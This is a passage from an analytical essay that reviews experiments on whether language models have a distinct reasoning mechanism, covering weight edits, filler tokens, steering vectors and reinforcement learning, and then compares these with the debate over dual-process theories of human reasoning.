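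Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed a model's weights instead of its activations. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They reasoned that a weight direction used for many different texts should matter a little for almost all of them, so changing it should sharply raise the model's prediction error averaged over many texts. Changing a direction used only to recite a single passage should hardly affect that average. Curvature measures how sharply the error rises.

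To estimate it, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at the output, which show how the error responds to small changes there. The main directions of variation in the inputs, v_j, have strengths μ_j, and those in the gradients, u_i, have strengths λ_i. Each pair defines one component of W:

component (i, j) = (u_iᵀ W v_j) u_i v_jᵀ, with estimated curvature λ_i μ_j

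In three late layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from two of the three feed-forward matrices. They chose these settings to suppress memorised passages, without reference to logic or arithmetic. The edited model kept these shares of its original accuracy:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
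| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model retained its ability in logic but not in arithmetic, although Han and colleagues put the two in one group. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added them up to 220 instead of 260. The damage to factual recall was also uneven. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while recall of company chief executives fell by 78%.

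Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the arithmetic errors. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need directions that little else uses. Only the second explanation would make arithmetic a separate kind of *reasoning* in the model. They also did not find an edit that damages logic and spares arithmetic, so arithmetic might just be more fragile. A small disturbance can ruin a sum because it has one right answer among thousands of possible numbers, whereas a logic question often has only a few possible answers.

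*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also separates remembered answers from worked-out ones, in a Qwen model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Some test questions had leaked into the model's training data. Resetting a few of the model's layers affected its answers to leaked questions, but accuracy on a test without leaks stayed at 70%. The researchers conclude that genuine reasoning is spread across the network. A more cautious reading is that this reasoning doesn't depend on the changes reinforcement learning made to those layers.

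### Language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, tested whether language and arithmetic occupy different regions of a model's activations. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters ordinary text in five languages, questions with numerical answers (such as the atomic number of hydrogen), and simple equations in digits or words. A linear classifier distinguished the language from the arithmetic with 100% accuracy at every layer after the initial conversion of tokens into vectors.

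The same method also perfectly separated "3*1-2=?" from "three times one minus two equals?". If perfect separation implied different machinery, the model would have to contain one subsystem for sums in digits and another for sums in words. Word problems from GSM8K were also grouped with language at every layer, even though solving them takes arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues infer that models have many arithmetic regions, one for each task format. It seems more likely that the activations at the end of a question mostly reflect what kind of text it is.

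Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention could show whether the abilities are separate. Merullo and colleagues' edit provides half of the evidence needed, because it damaged arithmetic while the model could still read a passage and answer questions about it. The other half would be an edit that ruins the model's grammar but not its arithmetic. Han and colleagues' results suggest that such an edit is possible, since overwriting language neurons hardly affected tasks in other domains.

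### Does reasoning reside in one type of weight matrix?

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) make the boldest claim about where reasoning is located. They propose that the most important part for reasoning is the output projection (o_proj), the matrix in each layer that combines the results of the attention heads and adds them to the stream of activations, and that the other matrices mainly support conversation. They offer four kinds of evidence.

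They began by comparing ordinary models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, o_proj had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. But a large change isn't necessarily important. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes a similar comparison that measured differences in gradients. These peaked in particular spans of layers, and their size did not track how much the weights had changed. Training doesn't always change o_proj the most, either. In a chess-playing model described in *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning changed one of the feed-forward matrices about 14 times as much as o_proj.

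Shao and Wu then transplanted matrices from a reasoning model into an ordinary one with 1.5 billion parameters. With the new o_proj matrices, its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 6.7% to 20%, or from two of the 30 problems to six. Transplanting the other attention matrices or the feed-forward ones reduced the score to zero, and with the feed-forward matrices the model wrote gibberish. Those failures show that the transplanted matrices didn't work with the rest of the model, but they may still contribute to reasoning in the model they came from. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, transplanting o_proj brought no notable improvement.

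For larger models, they trained selected parts on 1,000 worked solutions and froze the rest. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Vocabulary layers only | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Vocabulary layers and o_proj | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary layers and all attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
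| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

The vocabulary layers convert tokens into activations and back. Training them with o_proj matched full training on AIME, but achieved only about a third of full training's improvement on GPQA's science questions. The comparison also lacks a model in which only the feed-forward matrices, or only the other attention matrices, were trained alongside the vocabulary layers, so we can't tell whether o_proj is special or whether training almost any large part would have worked. The frozen parts were also still running, so a small adjustment to o_proj may have made better use of abilities that depend on the whole model.

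The remaining test comes closest to the question of removal, but it measured the wrong ability. Shao and Wu disabled each type of matrix in layers 5 to 30 of a 64-layer model and judged whether it could still hold a conversation, not whether it could still reason. It could when they set o_proj to zero, and also when they zeroed v_proj, the matrix that prepares the information each head passes on. Their own equation explains why the results matched:

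attention output = W_o × (weighted average of W_v x over positions in the text)

If either W_o or W_v is zero, the output is zero, so the two ablations are identical. Zeroing either of the matrices that set the attention weights instead gives every position equal weight, so the layer adds an average of the whole text so far. That could explain the gibberish that followed, even if the model has no division between reasoning and conversation. The ratings shown are for a single conversation, although Shao and Wu say that others gave similar results.

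Later attempts to find where reasoning resides have given different answers. *ReasonAny* (2026) places it in the weights with the smallest gradients. Adding just the changes to those weights from a reasoning model gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of up to 83% on GSM8K, while adding the changes to the weights with the largest gradients made performance collapse. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) removed selected components from different matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the average damage to five reasoning tasks:

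| Matrices | Damage to reasoning |
|---|---|
| Those that set the attention weights | 19.5 |
| Feed-forward | 15.3 |
| v_proj and o_proj | 11.6 |
| Attention and feed-forward together | 27.4 |
| Random control | 2.0 |

The amounts removed differed between matrix types, so the order of the first three rows is uncertain. But if o_proj dominated reasoning, damaging the other matrices should have had much less effect than it did.

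## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning switch on a hidden ability?

Asking for step-by-step reasoning seems to bring out abilities a model already has, largely because the model writes out intermediate steps and then uses them to reach its answer. This doesn't require switching on a separate reasoning subsystem.

Kojima and colleagues inferred that "Let's think step by step" brings out a latent capability. The prompt may also help by adding computation, since a longer response takes the model through its layers more times before it reaches a final answer, whatever the words are. It may also help because the model writes down intermediate results, which the same machinery can then use. These explanations are compatible, and *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) states that it is still unclear why long reasoning helps.

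### A sum worked in writing

The sum 4,687 + 5,312 is 9,999, but 4,687 + 5,313 is 10,000. Raising the last digit by one changes every digit of the answer, including the first. A model that answers straight away writes the first digit first, so it must already have worked out the carries from every column. If it writes out the school method, it can start from the right instead. For 4,687 + 5,316, the working looks like this:

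| Column | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 6 | 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| Tens | 8, 1 and the carry | 10, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 6, 3 and the carry | 10, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| Thousands | 4, 5 and the carry | 10, so the answer is 10,003 |

Each row adds two digits and a carry. The model can do the last row with the same ability it used for the first, and a 40-digit sum would need more rows of the same difficulty.

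Writing out intermediate results also removes a limit on how many steps the model can do in sequence. Within the model, information passes from earlier positions to later ones only as it moves up through the layers, so a calculation in Qwen3-8B has 36 layers to finish, however many tokens surround it. Once the model writes down a result, that token re-enters at the first layer, and the calculation can continue for another 36 layers.

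If we replace the written steps with a row of dots, the model still gets extra positions to compute in, but it has no intermediate results, such as carries, to read back. If extra computation explains the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, the dots should help about as much as the written steps.

### Computation without words

In early experiments described in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the chain of thought with dots in commercial models and found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues (2024) got small models to use such filler tokens, but only after training them specifically to do so.

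Some larger models benefit from filler text without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). They put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the word "Answer:", and included five worked examples that also contained filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
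| Recall two facts and add | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall and spell | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve linked equations | Find one unknown, then use it to find the next | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

To see what the models computed at the dots, the researchers translated the activations there into words from the vocabulary. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number was readable at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. The model also used this information. When Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the dots from one question into another, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave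 that answer 13% of the time.

But computing over dots differs from reasoning in writing. With dots, DeepSeek V3 formed the intermediate results of the linked equations in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately. It just spread them over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared right before the model wrote it down, as we would expect if the text stores results for later steps.

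Filler can also help or harm for reasons unrelated to computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that filler never helped Qwen3-235B with an arithmetic task, where accuracy stayed near zero. On multiplication, the model scored 90.6%. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5%, but using the names of animals or colours cut accuracy to almost zero. If only the extra positions mattered, animals should have worked as well as numbers. The researchers conclude that some fillers shift the model into a different mode of responding, which is closer to the latent-capability explanation. No filler matched an ordinary chain of thought.

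Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that adding filler tokens raised the scores of a model with 1.7 billion parameters by up to 12.4 points, and those of larger models by much less. They take this as a sign that small models lack computing capacity. But they used likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests, so some of the 12.4-point gain may be an artefact of the scoring method.

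Extra computation thus helps some models on some problems, but it doesn't explain why written reasoning works so much better. It helps least with long arithmetic, where storing results matters most.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

A more direct test of the latent-capability explanation is to change the activations of a model that doesn't reason at length so that it does. This requires finding directions in the activations that correspond to reasoning behaviours. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for them in models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They used GPT-4o to label the passages in 500 chains of thought where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tried out an example. The direction for each behaviour was the average activation around its passages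 minus the average over all the chains.

Adding the resulting vector made the behaviour more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. So the models' tendency to backtrack depends on a direction that can be strengthened or weakened. The experiment measured how often each behaviour appeared, not whether the answers improved. Because the vectors came from models already trained to reason, they can't show what those models had before that training.

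In a later study, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared reasoning models with the base models from which developers had made them. They built a hybrid of the two:

1. Sort the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps", using a small network trained on its activations.
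2. Run the base model over the reasoning model's text and find the places where it would have chosen a different next token.
3. For each category, train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token at those places. A second small network learns how strongly to apply it.
4. Let the base model answer new questions. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, classify the reasoning model's activations and add the vector for that category to the base model's.

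The reasoning model thus decides when to intervene and with which vector, but the base model generates the text. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Across four pairs in which the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning alone, recovery averaged about 76% on three mathematics tests, with vectors added at roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery was far lower when the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's chains of thought, which researchers call distillation. These are the results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

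| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

The study gives an average of 11% for distillation, which matches the four distilled models and QwQ-32B taken together. The four alone average 8.5%.

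Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because it gives very small gaps between base and reasoning models the same weight as large ones. The smallest pair of models recovered 95% of the gap on MATH-500, but that gap was only 9 points. The two largest pairs trained by reinforcement learning recovered an average of 52% on the two harder tests.

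### Did the vectors reveal an ability or add one?

The researchers trained the vectors on the reasoning model's next tokens. This could have given the base model something it lacked, in which case the hybrid's success wouldn't show that the base model already had the ability to reason.

In two of the pairs, the complete method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. In control runs on the same pairs, choosing a category at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random places recovered 28% in the larger pair and made the smaller one worse. So the content of the vectors and the timing both matter. But a random vector has had no training, so comparing against one can't show what the training added.

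The distilled models are a better control for this. The researchers trained vectors for these models in the same way, on the same kind of tokens, and the hybrids hardly improved. If the training could put any behaviour into a base model, it should have worked there too. A handful of vectors also has little room for new knowledge, and the method applies them to a small share of tokens.

Neither point is conclusive. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so the resulting text probably stays closer to what the base model would have written. A few vectors can more easily make up a small difference in style than a large one. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their training method may have failed on the distilled models. Finally, the reasoning model runs alongside the hybrid throughout, so every intervention gives the base model information about where a stronger model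 would have continued differently. The base model doesn't have this help when it runs alone.

The prompts also differed. The base model and the hybrid got only the question, so that the prompt wouldn't suggest any reasoning, while the reasoning model was told to reason step by step. Giving the base model that instruction might have closed part of the gap without any vectors. A stricter experiment would give every model the same instruction and extract the vectors from the base model's own text, for example from the rare answers in which it checks its work.

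The hybrid doesn't show that the base model has a separate subsystem for reasoning, even if the base model already had the ability. The vectors make the base model more likely to start a calculation or split up a problem. The researchers didn't test whether it then calculates with different parts than when it answers directly.

### A hundred thousand numbers, or one word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues froze an existing model, added one vector to the output of each layer, and trained only those vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. They did not use a reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this means training about 100,000 numbers instead of 7 billion. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

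| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling tokens at random by probability | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One trained vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors achieved at least 95% of the gain from full training in both models, measured from the starting point in the first row. A single vector in one of Qwen's middle layers reached about 40%.

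The second row shows that Llama gained 9.8 points from taking its most probable token each time, two thirds of the 14.7 points it gained from full training. For Qwen, the share was about a third. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning here, especially for Llama, came from keeping the model from choosing less likely and worse continuations.

The vector in the last layer is particularly informative because no later layer processes it, so it can affect only which token comes next. In Qwen it nonetheless achieved about half of the gain from full training, measured from the first row. It mainly made the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and put "To" after the prompt instead, they got about three quarters of the same improvement. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

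An answer that starts with "To" probably continues with a phrase such as "To find the area, we first need", which leads to written working. The first word makes a large difference because the text the model has written becomes part of its input, and each sentence makes some continuations more likely than others. "Let's think step by step" may work in a similar way. The word "To" switched on a way of writing, and the ability was latent in the sense that the model had it but seldom used it.

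Vectors in earlier layers produced larger gains than the last layer's vector, and their effects pointed in different directions from its effect. Sinii and colleagues traced the vector in Qwen's second-to-last layer and found that it worked mostly through the feed-forward network, leaving the attention patterns unchanged. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. They couldn't determine how the middle layers' vectors work.

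### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

If a base model can already reason, reinforcement learning may only make its good answers more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability

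pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance per attempt almost always succeeds at least once in 256 attempts. With invented figures for two problems, training could have this effect:

| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, yet there is a problem that it can no longer solve at all.

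Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but base models overtook them at tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models were also already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems that their base models couldn't, which fits the results from Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids.

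A model given many attempts may also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random picks would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one correct chain for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 on GSM8K. Guessing therefore explains little of the base models' success on these problems. Still, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has the ability only in a loose sense, since nobody could rely on it without a way to recognise the right answer.

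There is a simple reason why ordinary reinforcement learning might not extend a model's reach. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain, a common method compares the attempts at a problem with one another:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

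Cai and colleagues got around this limit with a few solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on the teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the limit isn't fixed. But the models may have learned the new methods from the teacher, so the result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities by itself.

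Stronger evidence for that comes from tasks that combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures they hadn't seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.7% on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning on single problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports similar success at combining programming skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

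The findings agree more than the debate suggests. Reinforcement learning makes existing methods more reliable and can teach a model to chain them together, but there is little sign in these experiments that it invents entirely new methods. Whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition, but either way the combination doesn't need its own subsystem. The experiments mostly involved open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Frontier models go through much more reinforcement learning, so they may differ.

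### What long chains of thought contain

Reasoning models don't always use their abilities well. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analysed 192,212 chains of thought from 18 sources, nearly all of them reasoning models. They used GPT-4.1 to mark where each chain showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, breaking up a problem or working backwards from the goal.

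Most models used nearly all of the elements, but they tended to start the same way. On problems with a known procedure, the most common first element was reasoning forward from the given facts, which opened 36% of the chains, and it opened 45% on diagnosis problems. Successful chains were more likely to begin by picking out the relevant details. Models checked their work much less on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, whereas people who thought aloud about the same problems monitored themselves about equally on both.

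Li and colleagues turned the typical order of steps in successful reasoning chains into instructions. For example, the instructions for a dilemma are to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions and trace the consequences of each. They tested 15 models on 11 types of problem. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | All problems | Well-defined problems | Open-ended problems |
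|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| All 15 | +0.9 | +2.6 | +4.4 |

These results are more modest than those in an earlier version of the study, which covered 171,485 chains. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported that gains in that version were up to 60% in specific cases.

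The researchers conclude that strong models have latent capabilities which they don't use without guidance. The largest gain, 18.8 points for the strongest models on dilemmas, is the least reliable. Dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the judge compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Following them may have made the responses more like Claude's without making them better. This can't be the whole explanation, since the strongest models also gained 7.2 points on story problems and 9.2 on applying rules, most of which have checkable answers. But the instructions gave the models a plan for each type of problem, and the comparison was with no instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the plan rather than from a latent ability.

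## Do humans have two systems of reasoning?

Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people for about fifty years. There is good evidence for a contrast between quick, effortless thinking and slower thinking that takes concentration, but much less for the idea that each belongs to its own system. Dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two types, can make claims of three different strengths:

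| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of answer | The same problem can prompt a quick, tempting answer and a more considered one |
| Two types of process | The answers come from processes that differ in kind, however many systems run them |
| Two separate systems | One system does all the intuitive thinking and another does all the deliberate thinking, each with its own set of features |

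Evidence that people produce two kinds of answer is often mistaken for evidence that they have two systems of reasoning. When someone thinks of one answer and then a better one, the same process may have produced both.

### From a card puzzle to System 1 and System 2

The modern theories began with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 would break the rule. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that only about 10% of people choose these cards. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions.

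Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975) found that people defended such choices by appealing to the logic of the task, even though they seemed to have just matched the cards to the words. Wason and Evans suggested that one process picked the cards and another justified the choice afterwards.

Steven Sloman (1996) proposed that an associative system and a rule-based system work on a problem in parallel and can disagree. His main criterion for separate systems was that a person can believe two contradictory answers at once, as when a whale still seems like a fish to someone who knows it's a mammal. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 to cover about a dozen such theories, and by 2004 his list had grown to 23. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous, although Evans and Stanovich say he meant little more by them than two types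 of processing.

### What Evans and Stanovich defend

Evans and Stanovich argue that there are two types of reasoning process but reject the idea that exactly two systems underlie them. Both now use the labels Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead of System 1 and System 2.

Type 2 processing depends on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information, such as the carries in a mental sum. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. Type 1 processing is autonomous. Once triggered, it runs without controlled attention and uses little working memory.

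Evans and Stanovich treat the other features on the usual lists, including speed, consciousness and bias, as things that often accompany one type of processing but don't define it. A fast answer may therefore come from Type 2 processing, and a correct one from Type 1. Type 1 also includes very different things, such as emotional reactions, unconscious learning and highly practised skills, so Stanovich calls its source "the autonomous set of systems". Evans and Stanovich still think the two types engage distinct systems in the brain, but not a single system for each type.

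Unlike Sloman, they think the two types of processing usually work in sequence. Type 1 supplies a default answer, and Type 2 may then intervene to change it. They call this kind of theory default-interventionist.

### The evidence for two types

The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the equation is

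x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2x = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post, cites an analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people got this right.

On the default-interventionist account, 10 cents comes to mind automatically, and only people who stop to check it will correct it. But the wrong answer alone doesn't show that someone reached it automatically. They could have misread "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00" and then deliberately subtracted $1.00 from $1.10.

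Syllogisms provide evidence that is easier to measure. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from premises, and varied whether the arguments were valid and how believable the conclusions were.

| Argument | Example of a conclusion | People who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | 56% |
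| Invalid, believable | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | Some millionaires are not rich people | 10% |

The premises of the third argument were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, but not that anything other than a cigarette is addictive. People still accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, presumably because they knew it was true. Averaged over the table, validity raised acceptance by 32 points and believability by 47.

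Evans and Stanovich accept that these figures show only two influences on the answer, which one process could combine. They rely more on experiments that limit Type 2 processing. In one, people had to answer quickly, and in another, they had to remember a pattern while they reasoned, which used up working memory. Both restrictions made people less logical and more influenced by belief. If the restrictions had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more often, which would have reduced the effects of both logic and belief towards zero.

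This rules out guessing, but a single process that uses two kinds of information could still explain the result. If it takes longer to work out whether an argument is valid than to notice whether its conclusion is believable, hurrying that process would have the same effect. State-trace analyses also found that one variable could account for many of the dissociations in this field.

The restrictions also have a fairly small effect. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which the restrictions lowered average accuracy on classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. People could still solve most of the problems they normally solved, so either solving them didn't take much deliberation or the restrictions didn't prevent it.

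Evans and Stanovich also cite studies of brain imaging and intelligence. In the imaging studies, belief-based and logical answers were associated with activity in different brain areas. People with higher intelligence scores are more likely to answer many of these problems correctly, as we would expect if overriding an intuition requires working memory.

### Four objections

Magda Osman (2004) argued that the evidence is equally consistent with a single system. On her view, intuition and deliberation lie on one continuous scale, and time pressure moves people along it rather than switching them between processes. Evans and Stanovich reply that this confuses types of processing with styles of thinking. They expect a continuum within Type 2 because people can apply a rule in working memory with any degree of speed and care. Their reply shows that a continuum is compatible with two types, but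 not that there is a break between them. De Neys concedes that dual-process theory doesn't specify the amount of time or memory load at which intuition ends and deliberation begins.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul (2009) objected that the theories "lack conceptual clarity" and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence. Theorists had listed many contrasts, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious, without showing that they occur together. If they don't, an answer's speed is no evidence that it was unconscious, and it isn't clear what would count against the theory. Evans and Stanovich agree that many of the labels are vague, but reply that a theory needs only one property that always separates the two types of reasoning, and that they have named theirs. This answers the objection for their own theory but gives up much of the popular theory.

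Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011) argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and can draw from a tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or a tray with 9 out of 100. "Choose the tray with more red marbles" and "choose the tray with the higher proportion" are both rules. On their view, people pick whichever rule suits the situation and their mental resources, so a second type of process is unnecessary. They also pointed out that six independent contrasts would allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of features, whereas a strict two-system theory allows only two.

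Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist they know of predicted only two combinations. They add that any process a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense, so we can't infer whether the two kinds of thinking share a mechanism from the fact that both follow rules. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's simpler explanation. Evans and Stanovich object to that explanation on the grounds that people who answer correctly can usually explain how, while nobody they know of has given believability as the reason for a wrong answer. But people might also fail to report an easy rule because they apply it with little attention. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that the default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process model they oppose.

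In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that the features supposed to define each type often occur separately. A skilled typist, for example, types on purpose but with little effort. Evans and Stanovich had already replied to earlier versions of this objection that most of the features only correlate with the types. Stanovich had warned in 1990 that a process people can't help carrying out isn't necessarily effortless or unconscious.

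But the reply still requires autonomy and low demand on working memory to occur together, since Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 processing by both. An unwanted worry may be a counterexample, because it starts by itself but can take up working memory.

### People who are right at once

If correct answers usually come from correcting an intuition, people who end up right should usually start out wrong. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this by asking 419 people to answer each problem twice, once with the first answer that came to mind and again after taking as long as they liked.

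Some of the problems were syllogisms. Others described a group, such as 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and said that one member was "strong". That word fits the stereotype of a boxer, but the member is far more likely to be an engineer because the group has so many more of them. Across four experiments, Bago and De Neys used instructions alone, a three-second deadline, a pattern of dots to remember, or both the deadline and the dots. Three seconds was about as long as other people had needed just to read the last part of the problem and click an answer.

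These are the results for problems in which the tempting answer was wrong:

| First answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When people's final answer was right, their first answer had been right too 74.8% of the time on the group problems and 87.6% of the time on the syllogisms. The deadline and the dots didn't make people less likely to be right both times, so hidden deliberation probably doesn't explain the correct first answers. But most people still gave the tempting answer first, as the default-interventionist theory predicts.

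Some of the correct first answers were probably guesses. When the tempting answer was also correct, people got about 93% of the group problems and 77% of the syllogisms right on their first try. If all these errors came from guessing between the two options, people guessed on about 14% of the group problems and 45% of the syllogisms. At those rates, guessing would account for about a fifth of the table's correct first answers on the group problems and half of those on the syllogisms. These are rough upper limits, and people were too confident and too consistent for guessing to explain all the correct first answers. Still, the group problems provide stronger evidence than the syllogisms, which have the more striking percentage.

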